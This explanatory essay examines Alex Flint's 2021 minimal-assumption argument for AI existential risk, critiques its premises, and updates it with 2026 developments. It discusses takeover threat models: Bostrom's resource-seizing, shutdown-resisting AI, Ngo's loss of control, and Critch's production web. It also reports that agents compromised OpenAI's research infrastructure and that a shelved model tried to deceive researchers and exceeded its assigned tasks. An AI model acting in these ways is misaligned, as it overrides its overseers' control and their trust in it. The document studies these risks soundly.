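# Alex Flint's "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" and the low-assumption case for AI risk

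## What did Flint set out to show, and which assumptions did he drop?

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* is an essay by Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. He published it in August 2021 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites for discussing the safety of advanced AI. It is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other writers had already argued that AI could cause such a catastrophe. Flint asked how little a person has to believe before the development of AI becomes worth worrying about. His answer leaves out most of what those writers were disputing, including whether AI systems will have goals and whether they will improve suddenly.

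The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-run prospects, gave Flint $80,000 in 2021, after he had spent about a year on his own alignment research. *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) quoted his wish to identify "the frames that we don't know we're using". Oliver Habryka, who wrote that entry, praised Flint for teasing out hidden assumptions, but added that he sometimes loses something important when he pares a problem down. That reservation is relevant to this essay because Flint pares down the case for AI risk throughout.

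Flint makes the argument in four stages, which he calls cases:

- The case for attention: people may soon build systems that have power, in the sense that small changes to them would have much larger effects on the future of life on the planet, and that keep running without human building-blocks, the people whose work every powerful system has needed so far.
- The case for concern: people will use and steadily improve such systems, which will give humans more power within years or decades, and quick gains in human power have in the past raised existential risk.
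- The case for intervention: ordinary supply and demand seem to set the speed at which machine learning spreads, so humanity has probably not coordinated on a wiser speed.
- The case for action: people could try so many things that only a very strong proof could show that none of them would help.

### Doubts about the older arguments

By 2021 some people who worked on AI risk had lost confidence in the reasoning that first drew them to it. One was Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had taken up the subject after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He gave his objections in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

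Garfinkel began by laying out the argument he meant to criticise, which he found in Bostrom's book and in the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. In this argument, somebody eventually builds an AI system with roughly human abilities. A far more capable system soon follows, because engineers can run the original on more computing power or let it rewrite its own code. The new system has some goal, and pursuing nearly any goal competently enough gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. The standard example is a paperclip factory's AI that seizes other people's wealth to make more paperclips. It is meant to show how a harmless-looking goal can have terrible implications, not to predict what will happen.

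Garfinkel first objected that the argument relies on a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI changes little for years and then a single human-like system appears within perhaps a day or a month. He put the chance of such a large jump below 10 per cent, a number he admitted was "somewhat made up". AI might instead take over more tasks each year, or remain a collection of specialised systems, as his colleague Eric Drexler had suggested.

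He also doubted that engineers would build a highly capable system and only then look for a goal to give it. If they reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, it will tear open the couch cushions to get at more dust. Its makers will notice this long before the robot becomes superintelligent, and they will have nothing worth selling until they fix it. He distrusted the step from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the goals we end up with will be dangerous". Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but we shouldn't expect real aeroplanes to have open windows, because designers do not choose at random.

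Because of these doubts, Garfinkel lowered his estimate of the probability of an existential accident by roughly a factor of ten, but he did not drop the subject. He told Lempel and colleagues that he was like a reader who finds a bad assumption in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and the proof may work without the assumption.

Flint tries something very like that, though he never mentions the interview. Garfinkel's objections concern sudden jumps and the goals of machines, and Flint's argument uses neither. But one of Garfinkel's points still applies. If AI improves gradually, people see trouble coming, small failures turn up before large ones, and institutions have some time to adapt. Risk may still go up, as Flint holds, but there is less reason to expect a steep rise. Garfinkel also complained that the newer arguments amounted to a few blog posts, and Flint's essay does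 little to address this because it is a blog post too.

### Three routes to the same situation

In an appendix, Flint describes three ways people might come to build powerful systems that run without human building-blocks, each taken from a different author.

Richard Ngo's argument for AI risk relies on the idea of agents, systems that pursue their own goals by choosing actions for their consequences. Ngo (2020) set out this "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the whole range of intellectual work.) The argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. A few months before Flint, Carlsmith (2021) made a similar argument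 with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also starting from the power of intelligent agency.

Ngo broke agency into six traits. A fully goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world (self-awareness), considers many courses of action, including long ones (planning), and chooses among them by the value of their outcomes (consequentialism). It weighs effects over great distances and long periods (scale), all its parts work toward the plan it judges best (coherence), and it adapts the plan when circumstances change (flexibility). Every trait comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none, while a satnav that sends drivers around a traffic jam is slightly consequentialist.

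Ngo was least confident in the premise about agency. He thought that intelligence alone does not produce agency and that training has to select for it. A language model might learn to answer questions that no human can answer and still have none of the six traits. But he also thought economic pressure would tend to make developers favour systems that can work out for themselves how to reach a goal, because such systems are more useful. Of the other premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, he was most confident in greater intelligence, then loss of control, then conflicting goals.

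Each uncertain premise added to an argument lowers the chance that all of its premises hold. If a reader gives each of Ngo's four premises an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. With three premises it would be 51 per cent. Flint's argument isn't simply Ngo's with fewer premises, though, because he adds one of his own, about history, and concludes less. He wants to establish a cause for concern, whereas Ngo concludes that machines may well end up in charge.

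Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how institutions could bring about an AI catastrophe, using the story of a "production web". Technology companies sell software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Firms that automate heavily close deals faster, so their rivals have to follow or fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from companies outside the web, and regulators lose track of them. Eventually production uses up the arable land, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live. Critch retells the story with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and again with banks automating to keep up. The outcome is the same each time because competition drives the process, regardless of which company or machine takes each step.

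Flint compares AI in such a world to the water in which people swim. They would encounter it as finance and government, and would hardly notice it as a rival species. Ngo had written that because so few people had examined how structural changes might lead to lasting harm, he was inclined to give such arguments little credence until someone did.

The remaining route comes from Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about emulations, which are working copies of human minds in software. Flint includes it because people could change every part of an emulation by trial and error, which they cannot do with a living mind. The fit still seems awkward, since an emulated judge is in some sense a human judge. Whether humans are the ones who gain power here depends on whether emulations count as human, which Flint does not address.

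### The assumptions he leaves out

Ngo, Critch and Hanson disagree about what AI will be, and Flint keeps only the situation that all three of their accounts lead to. In the table below, "take-off" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which may be fast or slow. A "principal" is a person or organisation that an AI system works for.

| Assumption | What it claims | Who leaned on it | How Flint avoids it |
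|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and goal-directedness | AI systems will pursue goals of their own | Ngo; Carlsmith | A system needs only influence over the future, which courts and financial systems already have |
| Reasoning about consequences | AI systems will work out that resources and survival serve their goals | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Humans seek the power, so it does not matter how the machine chooses its actions |
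| Fast or slow take-off | Far more capable AI will arrive suddenly, or will arrive by degrees | Yudkowsky (fast); Critch's production web (slow) | He relies on ordinary step-by-step improvement and says that humans gain power at either speed |
| One or many systems, one or many principals | A single system will dominate, or many will interact on behalf of many parties | Bostrom (one system); Critch (many) | Humans gain power in every combination |
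| Newly built AI or emulated minds | Advanced AI will come from new designs, or from copies of human minds | Ngo (new designs); Hanson (copies) | People can improve either one by trial and error |
| Eventual loss of human power | Alignment is so difficult that control will pass to machines | Ngo | Humans gain power first, whatever happens later |

Whether there is one AI system or many affects which research seems worth doing. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) sorted research areas by how many humans and how many AI systems they involve. Critch gave preference learning, which teaches one system what one person wants, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, and wanted more work on "multi/multi" settings, where several principals govern several powerful systems. Flint sympathised with readers who get lost among so many scenarios,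 and he hoped that an argument common to all of them would give readers a stable starting point for exploring them.

The last row of the table is the boldest omission, because loss of control was the danger most accounts described. Flint grants that it may happen. Humans might hold their new power for minutes before a single self-improving system takes it, for decades before a web of AI services does, or until the end of the universe. His argument requires only a period in which humans gain power quickly, which he says occurs in each case.

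Flint's argument still depends partly on the speed of take-off. It works much better for slow and moderate take-offs than for one that lasts minutes. If a machine takes over within minutes of its makers' success, the takeover does the damage, and the humans' brief success beforehand explains very little. Flint also says that humans will gain power over years or decades in any of these scenarios, which fits the minutes-long one only if the years of improvement leading up to it count.

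Flint leaves out the assumptions that AI systems will be agents and that alignment is hard, but he doesn't deny either. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether Ngo is right about them. If Ngo is right about both, the danger he describes adds to the one Flint describes.

### The prediction about agency

Flint modeled this approach on an earlier change in the field. He recalls that people in the early days of AI alignment argued a great deal about fast take-off. They stopped resting their arguments on it once they saw that the situation was worrying whether take-off was fast or slow, but they didn't conclude that the fast take-off arguments were wrong. He expected agency and goal-directedness to be similarly "de-emphasized as an unnecessary predicate".

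The prediction depends on a distinction between a problem and its solution. Flint thinks a thorough understanding of agency is central to solving alignment, since anyone who wants to build a safe system has to know what it might be trying to do. He does not think it is central to the problem, because a person can see that AI is dangerous without settling what an agent is. He made similar remarks in a review of another author's post on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, where he said that whether anything is an agent, even a human being, depends on who is looking. He then asked what anyone should do about AI risk if that is so, and had no answer.

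The prediction gained support slowly at first. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2022) observed that a long debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo began from "some very strong assumptions", including that superintelligent AI is coming. Nielsen (2025) gave the prediction better support in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence will confer, whether or not any system goes rogue. Nielsen added that many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue system implausible. An argument like Flint's might keep such readers from dismissing the risk.

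Agents of a kind now exist, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) starts from the fact that organisations are rapidly deploying them. Flint expected the assumption to fade because the arguments could be made without it, but part of it has faded because it came true. The sale of software that carries out tasks does not imply that a system will have large-scale goals of its own, which is the part that worried Ngo.

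## Why would AI that runs without people be a cause for concern?

Courts, banks and governments have always depended on people to do their work, and Flint thinks AI might end that dependence. He makes the cases for attention and concern in ordinary prose, but they amount to six premises:

1. Every powerful system in the world today uses people as building-blocks.
2. People may soon build powerful systems that do not.
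3. Once people can build a powerful kind of system, they tend to deploy it for their own ends.
4. People steadily improve whatever they can change by trial and error, and they could improve every part of a system that has no people in it.
5. People will therefore gain power over years or decades, even if they later lose it.
6. Gains in human power have raised existential risk, even leaving AI out of the count.

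The first two make up the case for attention. Flint compares a reader who accepts only those to someone who discovers an object in the solar system unlike any planet, moon or comet. The object deserves a look, but there is no reason yet for alarm. He relies on the other four to justify alarm.

### Power without building-blocks

Flint defines a system's power by how much a small change to the system would alter the future. This doesn't depend on intentions, so the definition fits a court or a stock exchange as well as a robot. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone can steer the system, so the definition would fit a virus that one mutation could turn into a pandemic, even though such a virus would not add to human power.

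In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint's first example of a system with human building-blocks is a court. If he took a lawsuit to a court whose staff had all vanished, nobody would serve the summons. Google's search engine also depends on people, although it answers each query without human help. It would stop without the people who maintain its software, data centres, power generators and internet routers, so Flint counts them all as building-blocks. Being a building-block doesn't give a person any particular control over the system. A court clerk, for example, can't shut down the justice system, and it may not serve the clerk's interests.

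Some machines can already operate without people, but they have no power of their own. The Curiosity rover, for example, can perform a few basic functions on Mars unaided, but it affects the future only through the people who collect and share its data. Flint is concerned about a system that is as influential as a court and as independent of people as the rover.

### Applying the test to an AI agent in 2026

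AI agents now do a good deal of the work of researchers at AI companies. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how this work is changing inside the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without human intervention rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

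An agent that finishes a four-hour task alone is still far from independent in Flint's sense. It might repair a broken training run overnight, but somebody chose the experiment and will decide what to do with the result. Technicians replace failed parts in the data centre, and other workers keep the electricity flowing. The processors come from factories that depend on miners, chemists and machine-makers in several countries. If all these people stayed at home, the agent would soon stop, just as Google search would.

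The company's staff also still direct the work. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI was still able to temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

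On a strict reading, a powerful system without human building-blocks would also need machines to run the power stations, build the chip factories and mine the copper, and Flint gives no evidence about when they will. A looser reading requires only that the system make its own decisions while people supply power and parts. That could come much sooner, and it would be enough for most of the argument. But Flint applies the strict test to Google, and no AI agent in 2026 comes close to passing it.

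### Will AI spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread over decades, with people in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes between new methods, the products that use them, and the slow process of adoption and adaptation. A language model is a method and a code editor that uses one is a product, and he sees a big gap between the two. In this view, much of the work left for people would be specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

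Their evidence comes largely from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

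AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this evidence at length and disputes it. The group, which forecasts much faster change, thinks the most aggressive users of AI set the pace, whatever cautious institutions do. Hospitals may be slow to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users, and little regulation prevents an AI company from using its latest model in its own research.

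The two sides also disagree about how quickly trial and error can work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a program can master chess by playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades. Safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to current systems' inefficiency at learning from data, and expects that efficiency to improve.

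The group has the stronger argument about adoption, but this helps Flint less than it might seem to, because AI can become influential very quickly while still depending on people. A hospital where every doctor consults a chatbot, for example, still needs its doctors.

Narayanan and Kapoor do agree with Flint that power is at stake, rather than intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". In the future they describe, people slowly gain a great deal of power from AI and continue to oversee it. People could therefore gain power from AI even if nobody ever builds a powerful system that runs without them. In that case, Flint's argument would lose its novelty and much of its urgency, but his worry about human power would remain.

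### Who gains the power?

Flint allows for exceptions to the premise that people deploy powerful systems once they can. For instance, most governments have renounced biological weapons. The premise needs little defense in the case of AI, since companies and governments are already deploying AI systems.

Flint's premise about improvement is more unusual. People have improved aeroplanes, cookware and mobile phones by tinkering with them, but they can't tinker with a judge's mind, so a court always has parts that nobody can improve this way. By contrast, engineers could work on every part of an AI system. This contrast is a little too sharp, because courts also improve their human part by selecting and training judges and writing procedures to make up for their weaknesses. But retraining a profession may take a generation, while engineers can improve a model once and copy it everywhere.

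Some evidence suggests that this kind of improvement has sped up. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Progress on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to vaguer ones.

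Better systems make people more powerful only if people can direct them, and they may empower some people at the expense of others. Flint writes of "humans" as a group and does not explore either point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that AI "should maximize human empowerment", and gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Flint would consider the same empowerment dangerous in itself if it came quickly.

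Flint explains the concern by comparing humanity to a typical teenager who is given vast wealth, social influence and the ability to remake the physical world at will. This would probably go badly for the teenager and everyone else. It might go well if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser, or if it came with a wise genie that knew the teenager's best interests and would act only on them. The analogy illustrates the danger, but the evidence for it has to come from history.

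### Natural and human-made risk

Flint's own evidence is brief. There is existential risk today, and he thinks there would be none, or vastly less, if people had not gained power over the past few millennia. He excludes risk from AI to avoid assuming his conclusion. Other researchers have quantified parts of this comparison, some before Flint and some after.

Natural extinction risk is the easier part to put an upper bound on. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant annual rate μ of ending the species, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual rate of about 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. They thought it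 was probably below 1 in 87,000, and below 1 in 870,000 if they counted the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed. Over a century, these three bounds correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

A long record of survival could be misleading, because only survivors can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it made little difference, unless early humans had almost no chance of developing science sooner than they did.

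Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are too new to have such a record. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Assuming that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. They acknowledged that estimates of human-made risk involve far more speculation than estimates of natural risk.

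Toby Ord, one of the three, made such estimates in his book *The Precipice* and discussed them in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put the risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that the natural risk couldn't be as high as 1 per cent a century, because humanity would then have had only a tiny chance of surviving 2,000 centuries (it works out at about two in a billion).

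Without AI, Ord's total is about 1 in 15, which is more than 600 times his figure for natural risk. These estimates are his own judgements, and they cover permanent collapse as well as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not take the numbers as completely objective or precise, since he wanted only to convey the right order of magnitude. But even if his figure for human-made risk without AI were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would still be more than six times his figure for natural risk. Flint is probably right that people face more existential risk now than they did before they became powerful.

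### Does more power always bring more risk?

Flint describes a graph of existential risk against human power that has climbed for ten thousand years, but there is less evidence for the pattern than that span suggests. Farming, writing and the steam engine all made people more powerful, and it is hard to see how people could have wiped themselves out with any of them at the time. Much of the rise in risk has come since 1945. There has also been only one human history, so nobody can check how often the pattern would repeat.

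The best reply is that several separate technologies contributed. Nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and genetic engineering threaten people in different ways, but all three grew out of centuries of earlier gains in power. Three overlapping cases can support a presumption, which is all Flint wants, but they can't show how much risk AI would add. A technology's effects also don't depend on the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised.

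The claim about speed is a weaker part of Flint's case. He concludes that *quick* increases in power have raised existential risk, but he supports this with a gain that took millennia. To show that speed matters, he would need to compare fast gains with slow ones of the same size. The history of the atomic bomb offers some support. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945, but Washington and Moscow had no hotline until 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. People acquired the weapon long before they built these safeguards, much as the teenager acquires power before wisdom. But this is a single case, and a slower arms race might have been dangerous too. Flint could drop the claim about speed and argue only that any large gain in power tends to raise risk, but he would then have less reason to single out AI.

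Power also protects people. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Living on every continent also makes humans hard to wipe out, since, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across a wide range of environments. Flint grants that some gains in power have lowered the risk. The figures above give a stronger reply for natural hazards, because if nature poses a risk of about 0.01 per cent a century, removing it completely would offset very little human-made risk. But new power might also protect people from human-made dangers, which those figures don't address. Better vaccines could stop an engineered pandemic, and OpenAI hopes that automated research will help people build defences against dangerous AI. Whether defence will keep up with attack is an open question that Flint's trend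 line can't settle.

### A peak in risk, and a gain that lasts minutes

Risk may rise for a while and then fall, a possibility that writers on existential risk call the "time of perils". On this view, humanity has become able to destroy itself before becoming wise enough to be safe, but if it survives this period, the danger will drop to a very low level and stay there. Ord holds a view like this. If he is right, Flint's graph will eventually turn downwards, and people might do better to get through the dangerous period quickly.

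The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this idea in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*. He considered whether people might become wiser or settle other planets, and found neither prospect strong enough to justify expecting such a large and lasting fall in risk. He also showed that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on that fall. Suppose that every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r. The value of surviving this century, including all that may follow, is then v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which can never exceed the value of a single century, however high the risk is.

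Thorstad's criticism partly supports Flint, because the upward trend is more worrying if the danger will not fall by itself. But it also undermines him, because preventing a catastrophe this century would then be worth much less than many people in the field suppose. A later catastrophe would probably destroy most of the future that had been saved.

All of this concerns gains in power that last for years or longer. Flint also allows for a gain that lasts "mere minutes", but there is almost no historical evidence about gains that short. The atomic bomb took more than six years to build after fission was discovered, and most of the danger came from what governments did with it over the following decades. People could hardly build an arsenal or drift into a war in a few minutes. The case for worrying about such brief gains has to rest on the older arguments about the goals of machines.

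## Does the argument show that more should be done, and that something can be?

A real danger may not justify more effort, either because people are already doing enough about it or because nothing would help. Flint argues against the first possibility in his case for intervention and against the second in his case for action. Both cases are short, and he admits that he doesn't have much to say about what people can do.

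### The economic default rate

In 2021 Flint looked at how fast companies were adopting machine learning. It seemed to him that AI was spreading at its economic default rate, the rate that supply, demand and profit alone would produce.

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* compares this to a world that produces nuclear weapons at the rate set by ordinary economic incentives. Flint concludes, without knowing anything else about that world, that probably nobody chose the rate. Market forces would lead to exactly that rate without anyone choosing it, but a coordinated humanity that considered every possible rate and picked the wisest might have chosen almost any of them.

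Flint is comparing likelihoods. In an illustration with invented numbers, 200 worlds are developing AI, and people coordinate on a wise pace in half of them.

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uncoordinated worlds | 60 | 40 |
| 100 coordinated worlds | 10 | 90 |

An observer who sees no gap lives in one of 70 worlds, of which 60 (about 86 per cent) are uncoordinated. An observer who sees a gap lives in one of 130 worlds, of which 40 (31 per cent) are still uncoordinated. In those 40, stray laws or public scares have changed the pace without any overall plan. Flint likewise warns that a gap would not prove good management, because a society might only have put "haphazard regulation on top of haphazard AI development".

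The figure of 10 is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that a wise humanity would rarely choose the market's pace, which is false for many products. Companies also sell mobile phones at the economic default rate, and this isn't a failure of civilisation, because leaving phones to the market is sensible. The nuclear comparison is persuasive because people already think bombs are dangerous. So the case for intervention also needs the earlier premise that gains in human power raise existential risk. Given that premise, there is some reason to expect the market to deploy AI too fast, since a company that deploys it keeps the profit but shares the risk with everyone else.

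In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a different reason for doubting the 10. He argues that the calls to slow AI down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Learning about alignment from the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right about 2023, the point applies even more to 2021, and a wise humanity might well have let the market run. Replacing the 10 with 50 lowers the chance that nobody is coordinating to 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent the example started from. But Amodei considers only what researchers could have done with the time. Governments needed years to arrange hotlines and treaties for nuclear weapons, so they could have used extra time in 2021 even if researchers could not.

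### How would anyone know the default rate?

Nobody can observe the economic default rate directly, because it describes a hypothetical world where only profit counts. Flint doesn't try to measure it, so readers have to take his claim that there is "seemingly" no gap as an informed impression.

An observer could look for signs of a gap, such as finished products that companies decline to sell, or laws that keep a product from willing buyers. These signs can mislead, because a company that holds back a faulty product to protect its reputation is still following economic incentives. "Rollout" is also ambiguous now that companies use their newest models in their own research. A company could delay a public release while its research speeds up, and customers would see only the delay.

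Flint considers the possibility that humanity is coordinating on other safeguards and leaving the pace alone. He replies that a civilisation able to choose a pace would need some reason not to, and that most likely people don't know which rates are best or can't coordinate on one. This reply is a little hasty, since they might have found a better tool. A stronger reply would be that serious safeguards usually take time. If every company had to test each model for three months before selling it, the testing would open a gap. The absence of any gap is therefore evidence that most kinds of serious safeguards are not in place.

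Flint also grants that humanity might come through safely without choosing a pace. He claims only that the ability to choose one is important and that people could help develop it.

### Is anyone slowing down in 2026?

Companies now hold some models back, which makes Flint's observation harder to repeat. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

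Profit might explain this decision just as well as caution does. Few customers want software that deceives them, just as few would buy Garfinkel's cleaning robot after it tore up the couch. OpenAI also hardly slowed down overall. Gangwar noted that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic's delays are better evidence of a gap. The company postponed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the training delay. Both steps are hard to explain commercially, especially in the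 month when the company first sold shares to the public.

The gap is short, though. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the lower figure, a difference The Straits Times connects to pressure from investors. The rule covers only new models, so older ones can keep helping in the meantime. It also restrains only one company, and without coordination the industry may slow down very little if rivals carry on as before.

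Amodei wants rules that would also apply to those rivals. In September he proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and warned that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators working inside the companies, limit the speed at which AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development more broadly. He rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

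None of these proposals passes Flint's test, because a proposal alone doesn't change the rate of anything. They support his conclusion, since people don't usually call for coordination they already have. Two critics of Amodei also describe an industry in which competition still sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example on safety.

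Another kind of coordination does exist. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six American companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers governs the pace of AI development.

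This is close to what Flint had in mind when he allowed for measures other than a change of pace. The audits could still slow companies down if a bad result stopped a release, but the accord asks only that companies fix the problems they find. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

A binding limit on pace would be much stronger evidence against Flint, because companies would have to obey it even when it cost them money. The United States has no such limit, and AI legislation there has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

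So Flint's premise needs amending for 2026, because there is now probably a small gap, but his conclusion still holds. Suppose a reader starts out believing that only one world in ten coordinates. Of 200 worlds, 20 are then coordinated and 180 are not. At the invented rates in the table, 18 of the coordinated worlds and 72 of the uncoordinated ones have a gap, so someone who sees a gap should still think it 80 per cent likely that nobody is coordinating. Flint inferred the lack of coordination from the pace of AI, but people can now read the accord and follow the bills in Congress instead.

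### Can anything be done?

Flint argues for action on logical grounds. The claim that nothing can be done about AI risk means that every possible course of action would fail, so a single exception would make it false. Only a thorough understanding of how a situation works could justify such a claim. People may understand the heat death of the universe (the distant state in which no usable energy remains) that well, since thermodynamics gives strong reasons to think it unavoidable, but Flint leaves some room for doubt even there. Nobody understands AI development nearly so well, so he expects that some course of action would work.

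A sceptic might accept this but doubt that anyone could *find* the right course of action. Flint answers that this is the same kind of claim, because it requires every way of searching to fail. If the sceptic then doubts that anyone could find a way to search, Flint gives the same answer.

Flint argues that it is possible to do something about the risk. This works against someone who is certain that nothing can be done, but most sceptics claim only that success is unlikely, and few people need to be certain before they give up. A woman who drops her ring into the middle of the Atlantic can't prove that it is lost for good, since a dive in exactly the right place would recover it. She is still right not to go looking, because she has no idea where that place is.

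The chance that some available action would work can be much higher than the chance of picking one that works. Suppose people could try 300 things, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, but a person who picks one blindly has only a 1 per cent chance of success. Even the 95 per cent depends on the attempts failing for separate reasons. If competition would defeat all of them, as it defeats every individual firm's good intentions in Critch's production web, a longer list adds very little.

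Flint's reasoning also implies that some actions would probably do harm, because the claim that no action could make matters worse is as sweeping as the claim that none could make them better. Amodei gives a possible example from his own experience. He writes that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more easily when it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Michael Nielsen similarly worries that alignment research may speed up development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. Flint does not discuss in this part of the essay how to tell helpful actions from harmful ones, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has argued that specific work needs specific arguments.

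Flint opens the case for intervention by asking whether extra investment might bring more benefit in some other area. But he establishes only that AI risk is "not already completely addressed", which is also true of malaria. To show that AI deserves the next hour or dollar, he would have to estimate how much it would achieve and compare that with the alternatives, and he makes no such estimate.

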